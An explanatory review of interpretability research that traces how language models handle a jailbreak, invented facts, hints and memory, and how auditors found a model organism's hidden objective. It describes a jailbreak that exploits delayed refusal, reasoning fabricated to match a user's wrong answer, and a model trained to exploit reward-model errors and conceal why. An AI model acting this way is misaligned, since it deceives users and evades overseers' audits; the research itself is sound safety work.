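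Lindsey and colleagues traced the response at several points. When the model wrote the weapon's name, the graph showed separate groups of features each promoting certain letters, and their effects added up to the right word only in the output. The model misspelled the word about 10% of the time, as one might expect if it was assembled in pieces. At that point, the features that lead to a refusal were not yet active.

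After the name appeared, features for the weapon became active, but features for *making* it did not. The request for instructions was in the user's message and the name was in the model's response. The attention heads apparently did not combine the two. Two features related to harmful requests or refusals were active, but at only about 30% and 10% of their highest levels on the direct request. The model's next few words came mostly from copying and grammar.

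To test this explanation, the researchers turned on one of the features for making the weapon just after the name, at ten times the strength it reached later in the response. This activated the harmful-request features and raised the probability of "I", the start of a refusal, to 85%. Turning on features for the weapon in general, at a range of strengths, raised the chance of a refusal to only 6%. This supports the idea that the model needed the combination of weapon and instructions to refuse, although ten times the later strength may be far outside the feature's normal range.

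The model then restated the request in its own words. This finally activated the features for making the weapon, to about 80% of their level on the direct request, but the probability of refusing was then only about 5%. One word later, the model still avoided giving details in about 30% of continuations. Once it had named the first ingredient, it almost always kept listing ingredients until the sentence or clause could end. The features that favour refusing competed with the pressure to finish a grammatical sentence.

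At the full stop, harmful-request features and features for the start of a new sentence together promoted the word "However", which began the refusal. The researchers then set the new-sentence features to zero. When they froze the attention patterns, the model still refused but usually began with "I" instead of "However". When they let the attention patterns change, the model continued the instructions, and the most likely next word had a probability of 98%.

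One of these two experiments froze attention, which blocks one of the routes by which the new-sentence features can act. In the graph, these features appear to affect only how the model worded its refusal. In the unrestricted model they also affected whether it refused, and that effect must have passed through attention, which the graph leaves out. A developer who relied on the frozen version would have been wrong about what happens when these features are removed.

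The trace also suggested that the model needs to reach the end of a sentence before it can start refusing, so delaying that end should delay the refusal. A version of the prompt that did this was somewhat more effective, as predicted. Attackers could use traces in the same way. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) for April included a short follow-up on an unsuccessful jailbreak, but presented its results as preliminary, like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

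### Familiar names and invented answers

When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Basketball", but when asked about Michael Batkin, a person the researchers had made up, it said it couldn't find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues found that refusing to answer was the default. The conversation-format features directly activated a group of "can't answer" features, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened them. The features for Michael Jordan activated a group of "known answer" features, which suppressed both the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features.

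On the question about Batkin, the model assigned a 99.7% probability to "I", the first word of its apology. Turning up the known-answer features reduced this to 9% and made "Chess" the most likely answer. Suppressing those features on the question about Jordan produced words such as "Hypothetical" and "Underspecified".

According to the graph, turning up the unfamiliar-name features on the question about Jordan should have made the model decline to answer. It still answered, even when the researchers increased the features until the model stopped working properly. Many of the successful interventions also needed strengths well above the features' normal values. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Earlier work by Ferrando and colleagues gives their account some support. It used SAEs to find features for known and unknown people and things, and showed that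 these features affect a model's assessment of whether it can answer.

The researchers then traced a real mistake. When they asked the model to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave the title of a famous paper he didn't write. But when they asked about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, it said it couldn't confidently name one. Several known-answer features were active on the Karpathy question, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Turning them up on the Batson question made it invent a work called "The Batson Principle".

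The mistake probably occurs because the known-answer features respond to a familiar name, whether or not the model knows the particular fact. The evidence is good but incomplete, because suppressing the features strongly might also make the model decline questions about Karpathy that it could otherwise answer. Applying the same suppression to such a question would show whether the features are responsible for this mistake in particular or for answering in general.

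### Working backwards from a hint

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers can read it for signs of a problem. The written reasoning is less useful if the model reaches its answer in some other way. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku to calculate 5 × cos(23423) and round the result down to a whole number. In the prompt, the user claimed to have worked it out by hand and gotten 4.

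The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied this by 5 and confirmed the user's answer. The cosine is actually about 0.755, so the right answer is 3. The model had no calculator and couldn't compute this cosine itself. In the graph for the digit 8, features for the user's "4" and for dividing by 5 activated a feature group that turns 4/5 into 0.8, which promoted "8". The model had apparently chosen a cosine that would lead to the user's answer.

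The researchers suppressed each of the five feature groups in this pathway. Each intervention reduced the probability of "8" from 67% to 9% or less. Activity downstream of the suppressed group also generally fell, as expected from the graph.

The researchers also changed the user's claimed answer, a simpler and in some ways more convincing test. When the user claimed to have got 1, 2 or 3, the model gave the cosine as 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 and agreed with the user every time. When they replaced the cosine with the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate, it wrote 0.8 and reached 4 whatever the user had claimed. The graph for that problem showed the model finding the square root of 64. Changing the claimed answer requires no access to the model's internals, but the trace suggested exactly what to change and what result to expect.

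When given no hint, the model claimed to have used a calculator and gave a cosine of −0.8939. The graph showed what looked like a guess and no calculation. The researchers note that the model could still have been doing something their method missed.

An explanation given after the fact can be just as unreliable. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the usual school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. But the graph for that sum showed separate pathways for its approximate size and its last digit. The model seems to have learned to do addition and, separately, to explain it as people do.

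### From a trace to a repair

Each of these traces points to a possible correction, but a correction could also do damage of its own.

| Behaviour | Correction the trace suggests | Damage to check for |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a dangerous request | Where a refusal is missing, strengthen the link from features for the specific danger to the general harmful-request features | Refusing to give safety advice about the same danger |
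| Late refusal of a jailbreak | Combine the weapon and the request for instructions as soon as the name appears, or make it easier to refuse in mid-sentence | Refusing harmless questions about weapons; responses that break off for no good reason |
| Inventing an answer | Make the known-answer features depend on the particular fact, not just the name | Declining questions that the model can answer |
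| Reasoning from a hint | Reduce the influence of the user's answer on the calculation | Ignoring correct information from users |

Lindsey and colleagues altered features only while the model was producing a response, and did not train any corrections into it. The closest they came to a fix was turning on the missing feature in the jailbreak, which worked, but on only one prompt.

The trace for the hint doesn't show where a repair should go. Cutting the link that turns 4/5 into 0.8 would only affect this sum, and the model still couldn't calculate the cosine. A more general repair would address why the model uses the user's answer. The researchers suspect that features for flattery or for using hints are involved, but the cause probably lies in the attention patterns. Kamath and colleagues' method for tracing attention, published four months later, was designed to fill such gaps.

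*ASGuard* (2025) goes further towards a lasting repair by using circuits to locate the parts of a model that cause one known vulnerability, then adjusting the strength of their activations. It aims to leave the model's useful abilities intact. The method relies on evidence that safety behaviour often depends on a few attention heads. The Claude 3.5 Haiku jailbreak would be difficult to repair this way, because several mechanisms contributed to it at different points in the response.

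### What a single prompt can and cannot show

The main advantage of these case studies is that they can reveal mechanisms nobody was looking for. A researcher who suspected that the end of a sentence triggers a refusal could easily test the idea without a transcoder, but few people would have thought of it. Lindsey and colleagues say that many of their findings surprised them, though they admit this judgement is subjective because they didn't record their predictions in advance. They also report that when tracing works, an experienced researcher can often spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture within an hour or two, before any follow-up experiments.

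The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and the researchers call them "undoubtedly a biased sample". The method worked poorly on long chains of reasoning, obscure subjects and disguised language, and it had not been scaled to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens. It is also much better at explaining what a model does than why it fails to do something, although a safety researcher would want to know why a model didn't refuse a request.

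A single case can show that a mechanism exists, but not how common it is. The study's traces of rhyming poems are among the few that come with a rough estimate of frequency. In one poem, features for "rabbit", the rhyme the model eventually used, were active before it began writing the line. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned the other half or the transcoder lacked the right features. It's also unclear whether the invented paper is typical of how the model makes things up or shows only one of many ways.

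Some of the checks were also weaker than they look. The researchers held activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guaranteed that the direct effects on features before that layer would match the graph. They therefore regarded changes in the model's output as the best evidence. All four cases include such changes, though people grouped and labelled the features by hand.

A readable graph can fail to answer the most important question. On one medical prompt, the model suggested asking a patient about chest pain. Features for two heart conditions promoted this answer, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under each condition, which is what a doctor would want to know.

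These limits matter most when a trace finds nothing wrong. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding no problem would provide only very modest evidence that a model is safe, and an example with invented figures illustrates why. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous mechanism, and that tracing would reveal it a quarter of the time if it existed and never raise a false alarm. If tracing finds nothing, the chance that the mechanism exists falls only to 0.075/0.975, or about 7.7%. The quarter is an assumed detection rate, which is different from the share of prompts that give insight.

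### Making the readings repeatable

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers cannot repeat the traces on it, but they can try the method on open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* found that cross-layer transcoders could reveal interesting structure with only partial human guidance. It also found hints that different kinds of sparse replacement may break the same computation into different parts, much as SAEs of different sizes do.

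In 2026 Neuronpedia added a tool for making graphs that include attention. It also added links to community projects for finding recurring patterns in graphs and for replicating interpretability papers. These additions make it easier for several people to examine the same prompt, but they may still group the features differently.

One automatic approach, proposed in November 2025, replaces some of the hand labelling with short test prompts such as "A city in Texas, USA is Dallas". If a feature is consistently most active on "Dallas", it goes into a "Dallas" group. If it is most active on "is" just before "Austin", it goes into a "say Austin" group. The grouping follows fixed rules, so the same settings should give the same groups every time.

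In tests on Gemma 2 2B, about 64% of the features carried over when the prompt changed from one city to another. This share was 80–92% in early layers but at most about 50% in late ones, so the features closest to the answer were the least likely to reappear. Across five prompts, the features in the full graphs carried about 70% of the influence from the input to the output, and the grouped features carried about 54%. The second figure measures how much of the graph the groups cover, not whether the features in each group belong together, and grouping the same features differently would hardly change it. The English test prompts also failed on a French version of one question until French test prompts were added. The groups had not yet been tested by intervening on them, so the method can make an interpretation consistent without showing that it is correct.

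## Comparisons of pathways across many prompts

Researchers can trace many prompts, some that lead to the bad behaviour and some that don't, and compare the graphs to find out how often a mechanism operates and which part of it makes the difference between a bad response and a good one. This gives them correlations between what happens inside the model and how it responds, which can help predict a bad response but may still mislead researchers about what to change.

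### Grouping and labelling neurons automatically

People grouped and labelled most of the features in the graphs described so far, but doing this for hundreds of prompts would take far too long. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this work. It starts from the neuron-level tracing method described earlier, so it needs no transcoder, and it has four steps.

The method first traces each prompt by scoring every MLP neuron. It multiplies the neuron's activation by the gradient of the total score of the five most likely next tokens, then keeps the neurons that account for more than 0.5% of that total.

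It then builds a **profile** of each neuron on each prompt. The profile lists how much each word in the prompt contributes to the neuron's activity, and how much the neuron contributes to the score of each of the five candidate tokens. Researchers more often describe a neuron by the words around the point where it is most active, but in Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens explained the neurons' activity well only in the first three layers.

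The next step is to **cluster** neurons with similar profiles. For two neurons on one prompt, the program compares the input lists and the output lists separately, which gives two similarities, s_in and s_out. Each is 1 if the lists have the same pattern and negative if they have opposing ones. The program raises any negative value to zero and then calculates

similarity = 2 × s_in × s_out / (s_in + s_out)

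If s_in is 0.9 and s_out is 0.1, the result is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. Two neurons therefore count as similar only if the same words drive them and they push the output in the same direction. Without this condition, a cluster could contain neurons with opposing effects, and zeroing the cluster might change little because the effects would cancel. The program averages the similarities over all the prompts on which both neurons appear, but the researchers choose the number of clusters.

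The last step is to describe each cluster. One language model proposes descriptions of what drives the cluster and what it promotes. A second model predicts the cluster's profile from each description alone. The program keeps the description that gives the best predictions, and a third model shortens it to a label of a few words.

Arora and colleagues tested the descriptions on eight hand-assembled groups of neurons for the Dallas question. Predictions from the automatic descriptions had an average correlation of 0.77 with the real input lists and 0.81 with the output lists. An expert's descriptions scored 0.78 and 0.65, but the automatic scores benefit from using the best of 20 attempts for each group.

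The full program also found sensible clusters for this question. Zeroing the cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%. But a sensible label doesn't guarantee an effect. On the sum 18 + 24, the program produced dozens of clusters with labels such as "sums near 42", and neither zeroing nor doubling any one of them changed the model's top answer.

### Harmful medical advice

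Arora and colleagues then applied ADAG to a jailbreak that Chowdhury and colleagues reported in 2025. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sometimes gave dangerous advice to a user who claimed to be in a hurry and to have lost track of their medication. Across about 150 variants of the prompt, the rate of harmful answers ranged from 0% to 88.5%.

The researchers traced all the variants, sorted the neurons into 20 clusters and calculated how closely each cluster's contribution tracked the rate of harmful answers. Then, on the original prompt, they set each cluster in turn to zero or twice its value and generated 50 responses per setting. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each response was harmful and whether it was coherent English.

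| Cluster | Correlation with harmful answers | Harmful when zeroed (%) | Harmful when doubled (%) | Incoherent when zeroed (%) | Incoherent when doubled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C9 | +0.71 | 12 | 90 | 7 | 13 |
| C3 | −0.70 | 88 | 20 | 21 | 7 |
| C8 | −0.57 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 16 |
| C16 | −0.41 | 0 | 52 | 0 | 9 |
| C5 | +0.74 | 46 | 42 | 21 | 10 |
| C2 | +0.67 | 40 | 22 | 12 | 7 |

With no intervention, 28% of the responses were harmful and 5% were incoherent. (Odd percentages can't be shares of 50 responses, so the incoherence figures may come from a different sample.)

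C9 and C3 had the effects expected from their correlations. C9 responds to a word with which the user complains about the model's earlier advice. Zeroing it cut harmful answers from 28% to 12%, and doubling it raised them to 90%. C3 responds to the mention of pills and seems to steer the model towards caution. Zeroing it raised harmful answers to 88%, though it also made many more responses incoherent.

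The fall to 12% is weak evidence that C9 matters. Harmful responses fell from 14 to 6, and with 20 clusters to test, chance could easily produce one fall of that size. Even for a single cluster, the researchers would need about 95 responses per setting to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference. The rise to 90% is better evidence because it is far too large to be due to chance.

Zeroing either C8 or C16 eliminated harmful answers, and doubling them produced more. Their correlations suggest instead that they are safeguards, because the model gave fewer harmful answers on variants where they contributed more.

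A simple invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose a feature T pushes the model towards harmful advice, but the words that activate T always activate a warning feature W just as strongly, and

harm score = T − 2W

Suppose features T and W are both 1 on one prompt and both 2 on another, and the harm scores are −1 and −2. T raises the harm score, since zeroing it on the second prompt lowers the score from −2 to −4. T looks protective when the two prompts are compared because the score is lower where T is higher, but this correlation reflects W, which happens to vary with T.

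Another possible reason for the mismatch is that the graphs explain only the first token of the response, but the judge assessed all of it. A cluster could affect the first token and the later advice differently. The correlations also use Chowdhury and colleagues' harmfulness scores, which came from a different judge. That judge rated only 5.5% of answers to the original prompt as harmful, compared with 28% here.

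There are other exceptions besides C8 and C16. Across all 20 clusters, the sign of the correlation was right for 8 and wrong for 11 in predicting whether zeroing the cluster would raise or lower the rate of harmful answers. Zeroing the remaining cluster did not change the rate. Many of the changes are small enough to be noise, but the sign was right for only three of the six clusters where zeroing changed the rate by at least 20 percentage points.

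The experiment also needed a comparison with random neurons. Doubling a cluster raised the rate of harmful answers for 17 of 20 clusters, whether the correlation was positive or negative. Disturbing this model on this prompt may therefore tend to make harmful answers more likely, in which case a modest rise is weak evidence about the particular cluster.

The zeros for C8 and C16 do not show that the model was repaired either. Arora and colleagues think C16 is responsible for following instructions in general, so without it the model may have stopped addressing the request. The incoherence rate of 0% rules out garbled text but not fluent, useless replies, because the judge checked only whether the text was readable English. A developer would also want to know whether the model could still answer ordinary medical questions and whether the change worked on other prompts.

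The automatic labels don't reliably predict what an intervention will do either. The program called one cluster "safety refusal trigger", but doubling it raised harmful answers to 66%. A description can still score well because the grading step checks whether it predicts the cluster's profile, which is itself an estimate from gradients.

### Harmless prompts paired with jailbreaks

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) paired 30 different attacks with 30 harmless prompts. They traced Llama-2-7B-chat, an open Meta model from 2023, using transcoders for its first six layers. They then matched features between the two graphs in each pair and calculated four measures of how the graphs differed.

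| Measure | What it measures | Correlation with a successful attack | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph deviation | Share of features with no match in the other graph | 0.210 | 0.264 |
| Safety suppression | Number of features that lose more than half their activity | −0.127 | 0.503 |
| Attack emergence | Number of features active only in the attack | 0.163 | 0.389 |
| Path rerouting | Average change in the strength of the harmless prompt's 20 strongest paths | 0.461 | 0.010 |

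For example, if a path has two links with weights 0.5 and 0.4, its strength is their product, 0.20. If the attack reduces the second weight to 0.1, the strength falls to 0.05, and the rerouting is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75.

Of the four measures tested, only path rerouting was significantly associated with attack success. Testing several measures makes a false positive more likely, so the usual threshold of 0.05 should fall to 0.0125, which the result narrowly meets. But only four of the 30 attacks succeeded, so the correlation depends heavily on how the researchers classified a few responses. One of the four successes began "As a responsible and ethical AI language", which sounds like the start of a refusal. The main test recorded only ten tokens of each response, though the researchers say that longer versions went on to give technical content.

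The result also changed when Wagle and colleagues analysed the first 16 layers instead of the first six. The correlation fell to 0.213 (p = 0.258), and the rerouting values for individual pairs were unrelated to the earlier ones. They attribute this to poor transcoders in layer 3 and layers 5–10. However, the original six layers, numbered 0 to 5, included two of these. The transcoders for layers 3 and 5 accounted for only 21% and 44% of the variation they were meant to reproduce, so this explanation casts doubt on the original result as well.

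Even a reliable correlation would be hard to interpret, because the harmless and attack prompts differ in topic. For example, one harmless prompt asks about cooking, while the paired attack prompt moves from cooking to a dangerous subject. The paths may change because the topic has changed, and the model may answer prompts with some topic changes more readily than others for unrelated reasons. A better comparison would use harmless prompts that change topic in the same way as the attacks.

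Another limitation is that links join features only at the same token position, so a path can't show one word affecting the model's processing of another. This matters because the important failure in the Claude 3.5 Haiku jailbreak was that the model didn't combine a request with a name that appeared later. The safety suppression measure also counts every feature that loses activity, whether or not it relates to safety. Its weak correlation is therefore little evidence for the researchers' conclusion that successful attacks bypass safety features without switching them off.

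Path rerouting looked much better on 11 prompts that lead from a harmless topic to a harmful one. All four successes had values of at least 0.88, and all seven failures had values of 0.67 or less. But the researchers chose their 0.8 threshold using these same prompts. They also added one of the successes to the group by hand after their keyword rules classified it as something else.

Path rerouting was exactly zero for all of a further 500 pairs, because the prompts in each pair were on unrelated subjects and their graphs had no shared paths to compare. These pairs included 42 successful attacks, so they might otherwise have settled the question. Wagle and colleagues rightly treat the result as a limit of the measure, not as evidence that attacks leave the paths unchanged. The limit would be serious in practice, because someone monitoring a model sees only the user's prompt and would have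 to invent a closely related harmless prompt to compare it with.

For each of the four successful attacks, the researchers set the three features that had become most active to zero, but the model still didn't refuse. They nevertheless claim in the abstract that targeted interventions improved robustness. They also mention experiments on several models there, although the attack results all come from one.

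Redundancy could explain the failure, as Wagle and colleagues suggest, but so could their choice of features. They chose three features by activity rather than effect, and these accounted for only about 15% of the new activity. The experiment also did not test the measure that predicted success, because it altered newly active features, not the rerouted paths.

### Reasoning that differs from the computation

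The trace of Claude 3.5 Haiku working backwards from a user's hint showed that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent how it reached its answer. Finding such cases by hand is slow. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CIE-Scorer, an automatic detector that compares each sentence of the model's reasoning with a trace of the computation behind it.

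Tracing every token would take too much compute, so the researchers first choose a few informative ones in each sentence. At these tokens, the model's prediction was uncertain and a different choice would have changed the rest of the sentence or what came after it. The researchers trace a small graph for the chosen tokens and use a neural network to turn it into a list of numbers that represents the computation. They represent the written sentence by averaging the model's activations over all the sentence's tokens at one middle layer.

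They then link the sentences into two networks, one for the computation and one for the written reasoning, and calculate the distance between them. The detector learns from labelled examples to make this distance small for faithful reasoning and large for unfaithful reasoning.

Shen and colleagues tested the detector on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's reasoning about four kinds of question. The table gives the detector's accuracy and F1 score. The F1 score is high only if the detector catches most unfaithful examples and most of the examples it flags are unfaithful.

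| Questions | CIE-Scorer accuracy (%) | Best alternative's accuracy (%) | CIE-Scorer F1 (%) | Best alternative's F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69.0 | 57.5 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Common misconceptions | 78.0 | 68.0 | 71.5 | 67.3 |
| Mathematics | 77.0 | 73.7 | 72.8 | 70.3 |
| Biology | 78.0 | 70.2 | 79.7 | 76.2 |

CIE-Scorer did best on every measure but was wrong about 22–31% of the time. Its lead in F1 was only 1.4 to 4.2 percentage points, and on three of the four sets the closest competitor was an AI judge that simply read the reasoning. The text also wrongly gives the improvement in accuracy on mathematics as 5.4 points when the results show 3.3, and a second set of results appears to swap the figures for mathematics and biology.

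If 1 example in 20 were unfaithful, and a detector correctly classified 78% of the faithful examples and 78% of the unfaithful ones, about 16% of the examples it flagged as unfaithful would be.

A harder test is to train the detector on one kind of question and use it on another. After training on the questions about misconceptions, it kept about 90% of its usual F1 score on logic, but most transfers to or from mathematics kept less than half. A detector trained to recognise unfaithful reasoning in one subject may therefore be useless in another that has no labelled examples.

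It is also unclear how much the tracing contributes. CIE-Scorer was trained on labelled examples, whereas the AI judge was given a written rubric, so some of CIE-Scorer's advantage may come from the training. Shen and colleagues compared it with 11 other methods, but not with a linear probe trained on the same labels and middle-layer activations. That would be the fairest comparison, given how well such probes did against SAE features. They included another trained detector that uses attribution graphs, which ran out of memory on two of the sets and was 10 and 14 points less accurate on the others, so their way of using the graphs improves on an earlier one.

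A more serious problem is that people assigned the labels by applying set criteria to the questions and the written reasoning, without seeing the model's computation. If a model gave a plausible account of a calculation it never performed, the annotators might well have labelled it faithful, and the detector would have learned the same error. Looking inside the model would be most valuable in these cases. Interventions could provide an independent check, such as changing a hint and seeing whether the answer follows it, as Lindsey and colleagues did.

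### Finding the step where an agent's memory failed

An *agent* is a language model that carries out tasks over many steps, and some agents keep notes about a user between conversations. When one of these agents answers wrongly, it may have failed to write down the fact, overwritten it later, or misread a correct note. Because the final answer can look the same in all three cases, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, tried to tell them apart using attribution graphs.

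The study used open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, running a memory system called mem0. Mem0 has three operations, each a separate run of the model. *Write* extracts facts from a conversation; *Manage* decides whether to add, update, delete or keep a note; and *Read* answers a question from the notes.

For each operation in each model, Mao and colleagues traced 200 successful examples and looked for recurring features. They then ablated the ten most common on held-out examples, and compared the change in the probability of the model's own top answer with the change from ablating random features in the same layers. In the smallest model, the difference between the two changes was 0.26 for Manage but close to zero for Write and Read. In the 4-billion-parameter model, it was at least 0.37 for all three. The order was the same in Google's Gemma-3 models.

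The researchers conclude that small models can decide what to do with a note before they can reliably extract or use its content. In one example, the smallest model replaced a fact about a user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking. The study gives better evidence of influence than the two jailbreak studies because it includes a random comparison and fresh examples. But the traces hold attention fixed, so they may miss a mechanism that small models use to extract facts.

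To diagnose failures, Mao and colleagues collected 193 wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model. For each one, they reran only the final Read step and ablated 30 features typical of each operation in turn. They attributed each error to the operation whose ablation lowered the probability of the answer most.

| Method | Failures assigned to the right operation (%) |
|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 76.2 |
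| AI judge reading the full record | 73.1 |
| Trained probe on the model's activations | 67.4 |
| Trained classifier using the system's records | 63.4 |

The advantage over the AI judge is about six failures out of 193, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the correct labels. Those labels came partly from another AI judge that agreed with people 79–84% of the time. The results list a score of 51.0% for a baseline that always gives the most common answer, but by the researchers' own counts it should score about 41%, because Read failures, the most common type, made up 79 of the 193.

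The method still worked fairly well on other data. Without retraining or new features, it was right 68.3% and 72.5% of the time on two other collections of memory tasks. On the original tasks, it was right 57.1% of the time for the 4-billion-parameter model and 70.4% of the time for the largest one, using each model's own features.

The procedure measures how much the wrong answer depends on features that Write and Manage normally use. It doesn't measure the failure directly, because both operations have finished before the final step begins. It isn't obvious why an earlier mistake in Write should make the final answer depend more on Write features, so the case for the method depends on its accuracy. Unlike in the earlier experiments, ablation serves here as a measurement rather than a repair.

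### Choosing what to change

The medical-advice results show that choosing a repair by correlation could make a model give more harmful answers. A developer using this method would target C5, which had the strongest correlation with harmful answers of all 20 clusters, but zeroing it would raise the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 46%. A developer who instead chose by the measured effect of removing each cluster would pick C8 or C16 and get a rate of 0%, possibly because the model would stop following instructions. C9 may be the best choice of the four even though removing it left 12% of the answers harmful, but nobody has checked how the model does on other medical questions without it.

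C5's correlation might still be useful for a monitor if it held on new prompts and no signal that takes less compute did as well, but Arora and colleagues didn't test either condition.

The memory study shows that a repair can be unreliable even when interventions have established that the features it targets matter. Mao and colleagues tried to improve the agent by amplifying the features for Write and Read. In the 8-billion-parameter model, multiplying them by five raised the share of facts recalled from 90.0% to 93.2%, and the share of questions answered correctly from 57.4% to 59.8%. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the same change cut recall from 83.8% to 21.8%, but multiplying by ten raised it to 86.6%. In the largest model, setting the features to zero improved recall, although they were supposed to extract facts. Mao and colleagues concluded that the features were better suited to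 diagnosing failures than to fixing them.

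## Audits of models with known faults

The jailbreak and memory studies started from bad behaviour that was already known. In an audit, the investigator doesn't know what is wrong with the model, or whether anything is. Audits of ordinary models are hard to score because nobody has a full list of the model's faults. If an audit finds nothing, the method may have failed or there may have been nothing to find.

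Researchers get around this by training a fault into a model, often called a *model organism*, and giving the model to investigators who don't know what the fault is. Because the researchers know the fault, they can count how often investigators find it with each method.

### The auditing game

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a test at Anthropic on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The planted fault involves the *reward model*, a second AI that many developers use to train a chatbot. It imitates human judges by scoring the chatbot's responses, and the training pushes the chatbot towards responses with high scores. If the reward model makes systematic errors, the chatbot can learn to exploit them.

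The researchers invented 52 such errors. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even for an omelette. They wrote many synthetic blog posts, academic papers and other documents that described the errors as the findings of a fictional Oxford study, and trained the model on them. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and never to admit why it did so.

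The other five errors served as a test, and the trained model exploited those too, along with new ones that the researchers described only during testing. The 52 behaviours share only one thing, which is that the documents list them as behaviours reward models score highly, so this result is good evidence that the model had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, and not just 47 separate habits.

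Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. After the teams had explored freely, the researchers told them about one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to explain its cause and list any others with the same cause. Three teams correctly attributed the behaviour to errors in reward models and identified the 52 behaviours. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

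Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a shorter account of the study, describes how the best team found the answer after 90 minutes of work by one researcher. The team gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active SAE features. One of them responded to training documents about reward-model errors, and those documents contained the list.

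A simpler method worked as well as the team's SAEs, so the team's success doesn't necessarily show that SAEs can extract knowledge the model was hiding. The researchers entered the same sentence into a search engine that ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and it found the same documents. The search needed no access to the model because the sentence and the documents are both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways.

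The SAE did better when the researchers started from a symptom, such as a recipe for a chocolate omelette. Features for reward-model errors were active while the model wrote the recipe, and turning them on and off showed that they contributed to the model adding chocolate. By contrast, searching the training data for text similar to the recipe turns up only other recipes.

The training data probably contributed most to the teams' success, because finding the documents was the key step. SAE features were a fast way to find them but not the only one. Behavioural tests also provided clues. For example, the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, and when the investigators wrote the start of its answer, it sometimes revealed that it was avoiding the subject of reward models.

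A game with four teams can't separate these contributions reliably. Even if access to the data made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without the data. The teams' access to the model also varied, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from their relative performance.

After the game, the researchers studied eight techniques with full knowledge of the fault. Two of them use a model's ability to write in voices other than the assistant's. Information about the reward-model errors appeared in 1.2% of samples when the model wrote the user's messages, and in 11.4% when it continued a third-person description of the assistant. Even the lower rate could be useful, since 100 samples would have about a 70% chance of including at least one with such information, although an investigator would have to recognise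 it.

### What the reward-model features drive

Finding a feature for reward-model errors doesn't show how that feature affects a particular response. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", which traced the Dallas example, also presents attribution graphs for this model, made using a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features. The transcoder's training data was general text that included the invented documents but no conversations.

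In ordinary text, one feature was active almost only on mentions of the Oxford study or the errors it described. The researchers tested it on 100 short questions and statements. It was active on all 100 when they were formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but on only one without that format. Five related features were active in 19–100% of the conversations and at most 3% of the unformatted texts. Training had apparently linked the reward-model errors to the assistant character.

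A feature that is active in every conversation can't by itself explain why one response mentions chocolate and another doesn't. The graphs show which other features it combines with to produce each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Directly trained? | Pathway in the graph | After suppressing the reward-model features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem it has just written | No | Reward-model and poetry features activate features for adding to a finished text | Probability falls from about 48% to 12% |
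| Telling someone who asked about law schools to call 911 | No | Reward-model and law features activate features for phrases like "remember" and for contacting the authorities | Share of responses falls from 42% to 6% |
| Telling the same person to vote | Yes | The same, but with features for voting | Share of responses falls from 56% to 0% |
| Naming chocolate as the best ingredient for a soup | Yes | A weak path from the reward-model features and stronger ones from general cooking features | Answer changes to "vegetables" |

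In the soup example, the graph attributes most of the effect to cooking features that promote chocolate directly. The researchers concluded that training had created a separate, "hardwired" habit of mentioning chocolate in recipes. Without the graph, an auditor might conclude that the hidden objective was the main cause, because suppressing the reward-model features changed the answer. A developer who removed only that objective might leave much of the habit intact.

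The suppression experiments are good evidence that the reward-model features influence all four behaviours. Confirming the full pathways would also require holding the middle features fixed, as in the nurse example. The researchers knew about the planted objective when they made the graphs, so their results help explain how it works but don't show that an auditor could have discovered it this way.

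### An open replication

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on the open model Llama 3.3 70B and released the resulting model. They used the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The new model also exploited the errors that had been held out of its training.

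This model hid its objective better than the original. After being trained not to confess, it almost never revealed the objective in 100 automated interrogations, even when the interrogator already had the answer. Both techniques that use other voices also failed in 100 attempts each. The third-person technique's failure is a real difference from the original result. The result for writing the user's messages isn't clearly different, because a true rate of 1.2% would produce no revealing texts in 100 attempts about 30% of the time.

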